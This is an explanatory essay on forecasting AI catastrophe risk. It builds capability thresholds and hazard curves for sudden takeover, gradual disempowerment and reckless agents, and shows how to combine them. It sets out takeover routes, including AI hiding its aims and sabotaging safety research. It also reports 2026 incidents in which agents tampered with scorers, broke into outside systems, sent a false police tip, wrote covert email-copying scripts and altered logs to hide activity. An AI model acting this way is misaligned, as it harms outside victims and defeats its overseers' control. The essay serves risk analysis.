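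This unevenness probably comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Some parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, are easy to score automatically, but it is hard to score decisions about whom to deceive and when to strike, and an AI can't practise them repeatedly on real governments. This is a reason to set the takeover threshold somewhat higher than programming results alone would suggest.

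### Why a threshold is a range

A specialist who names a single capability level for a scenario gives a false impression of precision, because nobody knows the right level and scenarios rarely go from impossible to possible all at once. An AI slightly below the level at which it would probably succeed still has some chance of succeeding. A forecaster can represent both kinds of uncertainty by spreading probability over several levels.

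Suppose a forecaster ranks AI systems on an invented scale and gives a 20% chance that takeover first becomes feasible at level 3, 30% at level 4, and 25% at level 5. The remaining 25% covers higher levels and the possibility that no level is enough. Suppose also that the annual hazard is 4% once takeover is feasible. The table compares this forecaster with one who is certain that the threshold is level 4.

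| Level AI has reached | Chance that takeover is feasible | Annual hazard, uncertain forecaster | Annual hazard, certain forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 75% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The uncertain forecaster's risk starts sooner, rises more slowly, and never reaches 4% unless the forecaster becomes sure that some level of AI is enough. It is reasonable to allow for the possibility that no level is enough, because Thorstad and other critics doubt parts of the argument for takeover, and even people who worry about takeover are unsure whether some of the abilities they describe can exist.

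A year without an AI takeover is weak evidence that AI is below the capability threshold for takeover, unless the hazard above the threshold is very high. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that takeover is feasible at level 4, and that if it is, there is a 96% chance that a year passes without one. After a year at level 4 with no takeover, the forecaster's probability that takeover is feasible should fall only to 0.48/0.98, or about 49%. Tests of specific abilities and attempts that defenders catch in time are much more informative.

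### Routes to a sudden takeover

In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, listed several ways AI could take over, which require very different levels of capability. At the time, AI could complete programming tasks of about an hour and a half.

| Route | Ability needed | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI invents technology that gives it overwhelming military power | Very superhuman | It secretly uses a company's computing power and gets laboratory work done |
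| AI outmaneuvers people through strategy and persuasion | Superhuman, if such persuasion is possible at all | People act against their own interests very quickly |
| AI sets up industry of its own, then kills most people | Possibly human level, but fast and extremely well coordinated | Robots or loyal humans keep that industry running |
| People give AI everything it needs | Possibly around human level | AI hides its aims and sabotages research that would reveal them |
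| Robot armies seize power | Not very superhuman | Rival states build huge autonomous armies, and the off switches fail |

Greenblatt thinks the fourth route may be the most plausible. The AIs would do useful work, such as curing diseases and expanding the economy, and wait until they controlled so much that people could no longer stop them. The last three routes all rely on something other than brilliance, such as coordination or resources. AI systems might also conspire better than people because they wouldn't have to recruit untrustworthy humans.

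Having several routes to takeover lowers the capability threshold, because takeover becomes feasible as soon as one route does. If each of three routes had a 20% chance of being feasible at some level of ability, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one was feasible would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The chances aren't independent, because an AI that fails to deceive its developers would struggle on most of the routes. The true figure would therefore be between 20% and 49%.

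AI systems may attempt a takeover before they are likely to succeed. Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared long enough. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act while its chances are still poor. Greenblatt adds that an AI might fear that people will improve their safeguards, or might be impatient. These AIs could estimate their odds correctly and still attack early. An attempt can become likely at a lower capability level than success, so a curve for irrecoverable catastrophes should use the level for success.

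Defenses matter here as much as in Sotala's argument. In Greenblatt's view, safety measures determine how capable an AI developers can manage at a given risk of takeover. For example, developers might be able to manage roughly human-level systems at a 20% risk. Whether the risk then rises or falls depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI does.

Greenblatt says that a big source of disagreement is how much intellectual work helps with a takeover, since physical obstacles that no amount of thinking removes might hold up an AI. No experiment can settle this safely. Researchers can measure separate abilities, argue about how they combine, and look for historical analogies, but these methods leave a very wide range of estimates for the ability needed.

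The best recent evidence concerns AI development, the only capability that TakeOverBench requires for takeover by self-improvement. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

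These results also show how ambiguous the tenfold uplift in the 40-hour comment is. By the employees' own estimates, AI has already passed it, but the pace of the company's progress has not doubled. People may overrate their own productivity, and slow experiments can hold back overall progress even when individuals work faster. Human researchers also still direct the process, so METR's findings describe people and AI improving AI together. TakeOverBench's scenario requires much more, since AI must gain abilities beyond human control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

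### How much AI could do people's work

The capability threshold for gradual disempowerment is the level at which AI can replace people cheaply and reliably in most kinds of work. The process could be completed even if no AI system were ever able to defeat an army.

The level of AI capability a government would need before it could safely ignore its workers could be very high. Even if AI did 90% of the work of running a country, the people who did the other 10% could still bring the country to a halt by refusing to work. The AI would have to be able to replace soldiers, police officers and technicians as well as clerks, so the threshold depends on robots, energy and factories as much as on intelligence.

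But people could lose their influence over decisions much earlier than their influence through labor. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the AI is in charge. This requires only that the AI advise better than the alternatives and that managers fear blame. The threshold depends on office politics and law as much as on AI capability.

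METR warns against reading its time horizons as a measure of how many jobs AI can take. An 8-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced professional. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. At an 80% success rate, he writes, the horizon in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

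Naam's evidence bears more directly on gradual disempowerment than on takeover, because an employer needs a system that works nearly every time on messy business tasks, while a system plotting a takeover might need only one brilliant success. The companies Naam studies are also among the most enthusiastic users of AI, so the average employer may be further behind. But his data cover only a few months, and the horizon is still growing, though more slowly than forecast.

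We should be even less confident about this threshold than about the one for takeover. TakeOverBench has no scenario for it. Researchers can measure whether AI can do a task, but they have no accepted test for how replaceable people can become before a society's institutions stop depending on them.

### What the reckless agents of 2026 could do

There is at least some direct evidence for the reckless agent scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills, using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents that had got stuck found one another and began cheating together, and that hundreds of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to attack it. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* dates the break-in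 to 11 to 13 July and reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, almost a week later.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate the case for six days, and they produced a 91-page report, according to Platformer. They found that the agents' motive was narrow. Many agents had essentially impossible tasks, and the investigators write, in a passage that Ingram quotes, that these agents shared the objective of tricking or tampering with the automated scorer so that it would pass them anyway. OpenAI likewise called the agents' actions an unintended "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test.

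None of this points to a hidden plan for power. The agents seem to have ignored the consequences rather than misjudged how likely they were. An agent that wants only a passing score may still do a great deal of damage to get one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how much further the agents would have gone, for example whether they would have resisted being switched off if that had threatened their score. It also cites the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

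Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other incidents from the same year as the attack. Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models got internet access through a mistake in another company's test environment and entered the systems of three real organizations. In May, a Google Gemini model did much the same to three companies. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide.

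In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of them acted against the live website of Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the test. When the researchers moved the test to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation.

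These incidents show that some agents will act against outsiders without permission, and that companies sometimes give them enough access to do it. They don't show that the agents could cause a catastrophe. The agents broke into computer systems, which is serious, but their victims could repair the harm. To kill millions of people, an agent would have to get from a computer network to something physical, such as a pathogen or a weapon, and past the people and safeguards in between. These incidents didn't test that, and they don't show that the agents could have kept going once somebody tried to stop them.

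METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, mostly in connection with a study from February and March 2026. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived people. Some came close in severity to what an AI would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a copy of itself that runs without authorization. But keeping such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down "appears well beyond the agents' observed capabilities". METR also noted that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs.

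That second reassurance now looks weaker. In July, some agents at OpenAI worked on altering records of their own activity to hide what they had done. Nobody has shown that they could have survived a serious effort to shut them down, but METR's judgement covers AI capabilities at one moment and could be outdated within months.

Missing model details also make the incidents a poor basis for estimating a threshold. The security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported cases of harmful agent behavior by 30 October, but only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, IT Brew reports in *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether more capable models behave recklessly more often, less often, or just with more success. Every count also omits the incidents that companies never detected.

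Poor judgement is also the only ingredient that may shrink as AI improves. A better planner might see that a drastic act would backfire, and TakeOverBench can't represent this because it treats a scenario as possible once AI has certain abilities. The danger from reckless agents could then lie between the level of ability at which they can do terrible harm and the level at which they reliably think through the consequences. METR's November results are weak evidence for this, since they show judgement trailing technical skill. However, METR tested judgement about research and arguments, and an AI that designs tests poorly could still know better than to release a virus.

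### Which threshold comes first?

Forecasters who combine the three scenarios often need to put them in order. A natural assumption is that the reckless agent comes first, then gradual disempowerment, then sudden takeover, on the grounds that doing damage is easier than replacing people throughout the economy, which is easier than defeating them.

The strongest part of this order is that a reckless agent comes before a takeover by force. In Greenblatt's third route, an AI that kills most people also needs an industrial base to survive without them. A reckless agent can skip that step, so it needs less ability for any route that depends on mass destruction. The argument fails for routes that depend on trust, because an AI trusted to direct robot armies could use them to seize power without ever having been able to build a weapon of mass destruction.

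How the thresholds compare also depends on which outcome counts. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" requires only the ability to cause a global catastrophe, with at least ten million deaths. For an adviser who counts only irrecoverable disasters, the reckless agent would have to be capable of far worse, which could raise its threshold above the point at which AI can replace most workers.

Gradual disempowerment could come first, because institutions can defer to a mediocre adviser long before anyone has an AI that can make a weapon. A government that guards its laboratories well might still let AI run its ministries. Gradual disempowerment could also come last. Greenblatt expects AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because their staff are expensive and the stakes for them are enormous. Computing power would then become scarce. He guesses very roughly that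 OpenAI used a quarter of its computing power for outside customers at the time, and can imagine their share shrinking to almost nothing. Automation elsewhere might stall or even reverse while the most capable systems kept improving inside a few companies. In that case, AI could be able to take over the world before it had automated most ordinary office work, such as accounting. Greenblatt's scenario assumes fast progress, and he expects a smoother path if progress is slower.

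Each step toward disempowerment also lowers the capability threshold for a sudden takeover, because an AI that already runs factories, drones and government offices can take over with less ability than one that starts with nothing. Greenblatt's most plausible route to takeover begins as what people would have described as successful automation.

The evidence since October 2026 doesn't settle the order in which the three scenarios become feasible. METR's report on Anthropic supports the idea that AI companies will automate themselves early, and Naam's data suggest that messy work elsewhere will take longer. Together, they make takeover before disempowerment more plausible than the usual order implies. The October and November incidents add to the evidence that AI systems are already willing to act recklessly, so the reckless agent scenario lacks only the ability to do lasting harm. A forecaster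 might reasonably give the reckless agent perhaps a 50% or 60% chance of becoming feasible first and divide the rest between the other two, without much confidence about which deserves more. Those percentages are a judgement, and someone who considers well-guarded laboratories a serious obstacle could defend a much lower figure for the reckless agent.

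## Turning a capability forecast into a dated curve for one scenario

Once the adviser has a rough capability threshold for sudden takeover, they still need a forecast of when AI will reach it and a guess at how dangerous each year after that would be. With both, the adviser can work out a risk curve for sudden takeover in a few steps and then do the same for the other two scenarios.

### The ten-year example

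An invented ten-year example shows how to do this. It uses the three scenarios and two capability trajectories, one fast and one slow, and gives each trajectory a probability of one half. The example is not a forecast, and year 1 does not correspond to a particular calendar year.

| Scenario | Yearly hazard once feasible | Feasible on the fast trajectory | Feasible on the slow trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
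| Reckless agent | 1% | From year 1 | From year 1 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2% | From year 3 | From year 6 |
| Sudden takeover | 5% | From year 5 | After year 10 |

The scenarios become feasible in the order that people usually assume, which could be wrong because the thresholds are so uncertain. The reckless agent has the lowest hazard because the adviser counts only irrecoverable catastrophes. For sudden takeover, the calculation goes like this:

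1. List the trajectories and their probabilities. Here they are fast and slow, with one half each.
2. Mark the takeover threshold on each trajectory and read off the year in which AI crosses it. On the fast trajectory that is year 5. On the slow trajectory it comes after year 10.
3. Set the hazard to zero before the crossing and to 5% a year from the crossing onward.
4. Accumulate the hazard along each trajectory. The fast trajectory has six dangerous years, from year 5 to year 10, and the chance of getting through all six is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. The risk is the remaining 26.5% (26.49% before rounding). On the slow trajectory, the risk by year 10 is zero.
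5. Average the results, weighting each trajectory by its probability. Half of 26.49% plus half of zero is 13.2%.

The 13.2% risk is an average that reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about which trajectory AI will follow. The risk is 26.5% on the fast trajectory and zero on the slow one.

The averaging has to come last. If AI crosses the threshold in year 15 on the slow trajectory, the average crossing date is year 10, which leaves one dangerous year within the decade and a risk of only 5%. An adviser who asks for a single best-guess date and starts the hazard there is averaging first without noticing.

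For a forecaster in year 1, averaging also makes the hazard fall between years 5 and 10, although AI does not become any safer. In year 5, the overall chance of a takeover is half of 5%, or 2.5%. In year 10, the chance given no earlier takeover is 2.2%. Takeovers happen only on the fast trajectory, so a world that reaches year 10 without one is more likely to be on the slow trajectory.

### The formula

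In symbols, the probability that a scenario has happened by the end of year *T* is

*F*(*T*) = Σₖ Σⱼ *w*ₖ *q*ⱼ [1 − ∏ₜ (1 − *h*ₖⱼ(*t*))], with *t* running from 1 to *T*.

- *w*ₖ is the probability of capability trajectory *k*. The probabilities of all the trajectories add up to 1.
- *q*ⱼ is the probability that the scenario's threshold lies at capability level *j*. These also add up to 1. In the ten-year example the forecaster is certain of the threshold, so there is only one *q* and it equals 1.
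- *h*ₖⱼ(*t*) is the hazard in year *t* if AI follows trajectory *k* and the threshold is at level *j*. It is zero in every year before the crossing.
- ∏ₜ means multiplying over the years. The product is the chance of getting through all of them, and 1 minus the product is the risk.
- Σₖ and Σⱼ mean adding up over the trajectories and the possible thresholds.

If the hazard is a constant *h* from crossing year *c* onward, the part in square brackets becomes 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, where *n* = *T* − *c* + 1 is the number of dangerous years. The formula assumes that the height of the threshold is independent of which trajectory AI is on. A forecaster who disagrees can replace *w*ₖ*q*ⱼ with a separate probability for each pair of trajectory and threshold.

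Uncertainty about the threshold mostly affects the early part of the curve. Suppose that on the fast trajectory, takeover has a 25% chance of becoming feasible in year 3, a 50% chance in year 5, and a 25% chance in year 7. The ten-year risk on that trajectory is then 26.3%, almost the same as before, but 2.4 percentage points of it now fall before year 5.

The same calculation for the other scenarios gives their stand-alone probabilities, meaning the chance that each would happen by a given year if no other scenario could happen first.

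| Scenario | By year 2 | By year 4 | By year 6 | By year 8 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless agent | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Sudden takeover | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 13.2% |

The reckless agent's risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% on both trajectories. Gradual disempowerment has eight dangerous years on the fast trajectory and five on the slow one, giving risks of 14.9% and 9.6%, which average 12.3%. Sudden takeover is impossible for the first four years but is still the largest risk by year 10. The scenarios would rank differently over the first six years alone.

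### A one-time chance or a continuing hazard

A yearly hazard doesn't suit every danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. A step risk spikes during or just after one dangerous event. The paper treats the arrival of the first superintelligence as a step risk because total risk stops rising once it either causes a catastrophe soon after arriving or, if it is aligned, removes the remaining dangers.

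The forecaster can treat takeover as a step risk in the ten-year example by replacing the 5% yearly hazard with a single 26.5% chance at the crossing. The ten-year risk is still 13.2%, but all of it arrives in year 5, when the yearly hazard would have added only 2.5 points. A government that waited until year 7 to act would be too late to prevent any of it. After year 10, the step curve stays flat until AI crosses the threshold on the slow trajectory, whereas the hazard curve would reach 28% by year 20 even without that second crossing.

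The choice between a single chance and a continuing hazard depends on whether later systems bring new danger. If the first AI capable of takeover is trustworthy and protects people from the rest, a single chance is about right. If companies keep releasing new systems and train each one differently, every release could go wrong, so a continuing hazard fits better. The reckless agent clearly belongs in the second case. Forecasters can also combine the two. A 10% chance when AI crosses the threshold, plus a 3% hazard in that year and each of the next five, gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.97⁶, or about 25%.

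The size of a step can depend on its date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, with a guess that each further year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. The risk would then be 45% for arrival in 2027 and 32% for arrival in 2040. These figures are very uncertain, but fast trajectories may well be more dangerous as well as earlier. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of METR's November investigation, Rodriguez makes a related point. During recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, each new model arrives sooner than the last, so developers have less time to check it before it helps build the next.

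The hazard might also grow with capability, since an AI far above the threshold should be more dangerous than one barely above it. Suppose that on the fast trajectory the takeover hazard is 2.5% in year 5 and rises by one point a year, to 7.5% in year 10. Its average is still 5%, and the ten-year risk is almost unchanged at 26.6%. But by the end of year 7 the risk is only 10.1%, compared with 14.3% at a constant hazard. If both patterns continued to year 15, the growing hazard would give 58% and the constant one 43%. Ten years without a takeover would therefore be much less reassuring if the hazard is growing. Better safeguards could instead lower the hazard over time, and a forecaster who expects them can enter falling values for *h*.

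### How far the forecasts of 2026 spread

A real curve needs an actual timeline forecast in place of the fast and slow trajectories. The forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts every few months. One of its milestones, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a median date of mid-2028 for this milestone in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

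In November, after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

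Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts from early 2026 are later. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, his median for parity in AI research is early 2031, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028. Parity is the point at which an organization would be better off firing everyone who works in a field than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, meaning that firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. In a summer interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. These forecasts predate METR's report, which found a much larger speed-up than he had expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had predicted AI research would go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

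Larger groups give later dates. In July, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' probability of such AI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

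| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Programmers matter less than AI to a leading AI company | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Same | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Human AI researchers matter less than AI ones | 2027 |
| Greenblatt | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Early 2026 | Parity in the AI supply chain and in war | Late 2034 |
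| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |

The late dates deserve somewhat less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But an 18-month record is weaker evidence about dates twenty years away, and a forecaster who is wrong about benchmark scores can still be right about how long the last few obstacles will take.

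The early dates depend heavily on one report that outsiders can't fully check. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Naam's evidence for slower progress comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable data, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

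The November update also shows how evidence changes the weights on trajectories. From the many trajectories simulated by the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland and colleagues kept only those that matched what they inferred from METR's report, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among these was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a match with a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

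However, three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only those unlikely trajectories means relying on the model's extremes, and it's hard to know whether they are extreme for the right reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. The forecast also depends heavily on the model's structure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than before, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. METR's report has now called that assumption into question.

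Most of these forecasts also give little or no weight to a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial one, and Greenblatt says his figures mostly ignore aggressive policies to slow AI. Governments and companies might slow down, so the adviser should add trajectories in which they do, with a probability for each.

### Why one milestone can't date every scenario

Many forecasts are about automated AI research, but some scenarios may become feasible earlier or later than that. Mowshowitz lists several things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until the point of no return, until a visible takeover, and until everyone is dead. These events could be years apart.

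After METR's findings, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to supply more research labor, the extra labor has to produce more research even without more computing power, and the research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken this loop. A simple extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) is more alarming, since it implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. So the gap between automated research and a takeover by superintelligence could be a few months or many years.

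The milestone fits the other two scenarios even less well. A reckless agent doesn't need to be a good researcher, so its threshold could be reached much earlier. For gradual disempowerment, Greenblatt's milestone for the AI supply chain and war is a closer match because it requires fully autonomous manufacturing, along with construction, mining and military strategy. His median for it is more than three years after his median for parity in AI research.

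The difference between the median dates of two milestones can be larger than the median wait between them, so Greenblatt warns against adding that difference to an earlier date to get the date of a later threshold. His medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two events is only about 1.75 years (given that research parity arrives before 2035). This happens because each delay has a small chance of being very long. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and the second then takes another 1, 2 or 9 years, independently. The median date is year 2 for the first milestone and year 10 for the second, which are eight years apart, but the median wait between them is two years. A forecaster who works with whole trajectories avoids this problem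 by reading both crossing dates off the same path.

The hazard can still be low after a model crosses a threshold. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A company may set an early warning threshold well below the point of danger so that it has time to prepare. An adviser who started a 5% takeover hazard on the date a model crossed such a threshold would be starting it too early.

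### The objection from false precision

The 13.2% figure looks far more precise than its inputs justify. Nobody has measured a yearly hazard for AI takeover, and calculating with a guess of 5% doesn't make the guess more reliable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* answers a similar worry by arguing that rough inputs are good enough to compare existential risks, since these differ by several orders of magnitude. That doesn't help the adviser much, because the hazards in the ten-year example differ by a factor of five at most, and an error of that size in one of them could reverse the ranking.

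Explicit inputs let people disagree about one thing at a time. If a specialist says only that the takeover risk is 13%, a skeptic can do little but offer another number. Once the steps are written out, the skeptic can say which input is wrong, and everyone can see how much that input affects the estimate.

| Change to one input | Takeover risk by year 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Yearly hazard of 10% instead of 5% | 23.4% |
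| AI crosses the threshold in year 7 instead of year 5 on the fast trajectory | 9.3% |
| Fast trajectory has a probability of three quarters | 19.9% |
| One-in-five chance of a pause that keeps takeover infeasible through year 10, whichever trajectory AI was on | 10.6% |

The hazard matters most here, and it has the least evidence behind it of any input. METR's findings could change the weight on the fast trajectory, but they provide much less evidence about how often a capable AI would try to seize power and succeed.

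Greenblatt also defends giving precise numbers. He thinks rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse, even though further reflection will probably change them quite a bit. This is a reasonable defense of choosing 26% over 25% as a private best guess, but it doesn't justify giving a government a single figure, because the government may take the precision as a sign of confidence. If the adviser considers any takeover hazard from 1% to 20% a year defensible, the ten-year risk runs from 3% to 37%, and the adviser should report that whole range.

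## Adding scenarios without counting the same risk twice

In the ten-year example, the adviser has three separate curves. By year 10, the stand-alone probabilities are 9.6% for the reckless agent, 12.3% for gradual disempowerment and 13.2% for sudden takeover. The government wants one number, the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, which depends on how often two of them happen in the same future.

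### The lowest and highest possible totals

In probability theory, the union of several events means that at least one of them happens. Of 1,000 equally likely versions of the ten years, about 96 contain a reckless agent's catastrophe, 123 contain gradual disempowerment and 132 contain a sudden takeover. If no version contains more than one of these scenarios, 351 versions contain a catastrophe. If every version with either of the first two also contains a sudden takeover, only 132 do.

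The probability that at least one scenario happens is no lower than the largest single probability and no higher than the sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is more than that. The same limits applied to the adviser's original three answers, and they hold however the scenarios affect one another. In the ten-year example, they are 13.2% and 35.1%.

To get a figure between the limits, the adviser has to estimate the overlaps. For two events,

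P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

because adding the first two terms counts the futures with both events twice. The rule for three events, which mathematicians call inclusion-exclusion, is

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The last term adds back the probability that all three events happen, which the sum counts three times and the subtractions remove three times.

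The easiest assumption about the overlaps is that the catastrophes are independent, so learning that one had happened would not change a forecaster's probabilities for the others. The chance of two happening together is then the product of their probabilities. In the ten-year example, the chances for the three pairs are 1.2%, 1.3% and 1.6%, and the chance of all three catastrophes is about 0.2%. The chance of at least one is therefore 35.1% − 4.1% + 0.2%, or 31.2%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each catastrophe and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same answer in fewer steps.

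| By the end of | Largest single risk | Total if independent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Year 4 | 3.9% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Year 6 | 5.9% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Year 8 | 9.3% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
| Year 10 | 13.2% | 31.2% | 35.1% |

In year 2 only the reckless agent is feasible, so there is nothing to combine. By year 10 the upper and lower limits on the total are 22 points apart. The independent total stays near the upper limit because the product of two small probabilities is tiny. If all three risks were a tenth as large, the sum would be 3.51% and the independent total 3.47%. Simple addition therefore causes little error when risks are small and unrelated, and the serious errors come from scenarios that overlap far more than chance would suggest. The three scenarios in the example are related because they all become feasible along the same capability trajectories,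 so the independent total of 31.2% is only a reference point.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts on methods for estimating AI risk in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They write that most current models assume that their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelers make it partly because estimating a correlation for each pair of inputs takes a lot of work. Five inputs make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. With ten scenarios, inclusion-exclusion would need 1,013 overlaps, including those among three or more scenarios.

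The adviser can avoid estimating overlaps by putting the scenarios in any order and asking each specialist only about futures where none of the earlier scenarios happens. If the scenarios are independent, takeover contributes its full 13.2%, disempowerment without a takeover adds 10.6%, and a catastrophe caused by a reckless agent without either of those adds 7.3%. The total is again 31.2%, allowing for rounding. Christiano's table of outcomes works the same way. But these questions are harder, since a specialist who has spent years on reckless agents may have no idea how likely they are to cause a catastrophe when neither of the other scenarios happens.

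### Ways to count a risk twice

Suppose that by 2033 a government has handed its tax system, its police dispatch and most of its supply chains to AI systems, and that in 2034 those systems lock the remaining officials out. The specialist on gradual disempowerment and the specialist on takeover would both count this future, so adding their estimates would count the same loss of control twice.

If futures like this make up 3 points of the first specialist's 10% and the same 3 points of the second's 8%, the two scenarios together have a probability of 15%, not 18%. Assuming independence would subtract only 0.8 points (10% of 8%) instead of 3. The point of no return determines how to classify such a future. If people could still have taken the systems back in 2033, it counts as sudden takeover, and if they couldn't, it counts as gradual disempowerment. When nobody can tell, either label gives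 the same total, as long as only one specialist counts the future.

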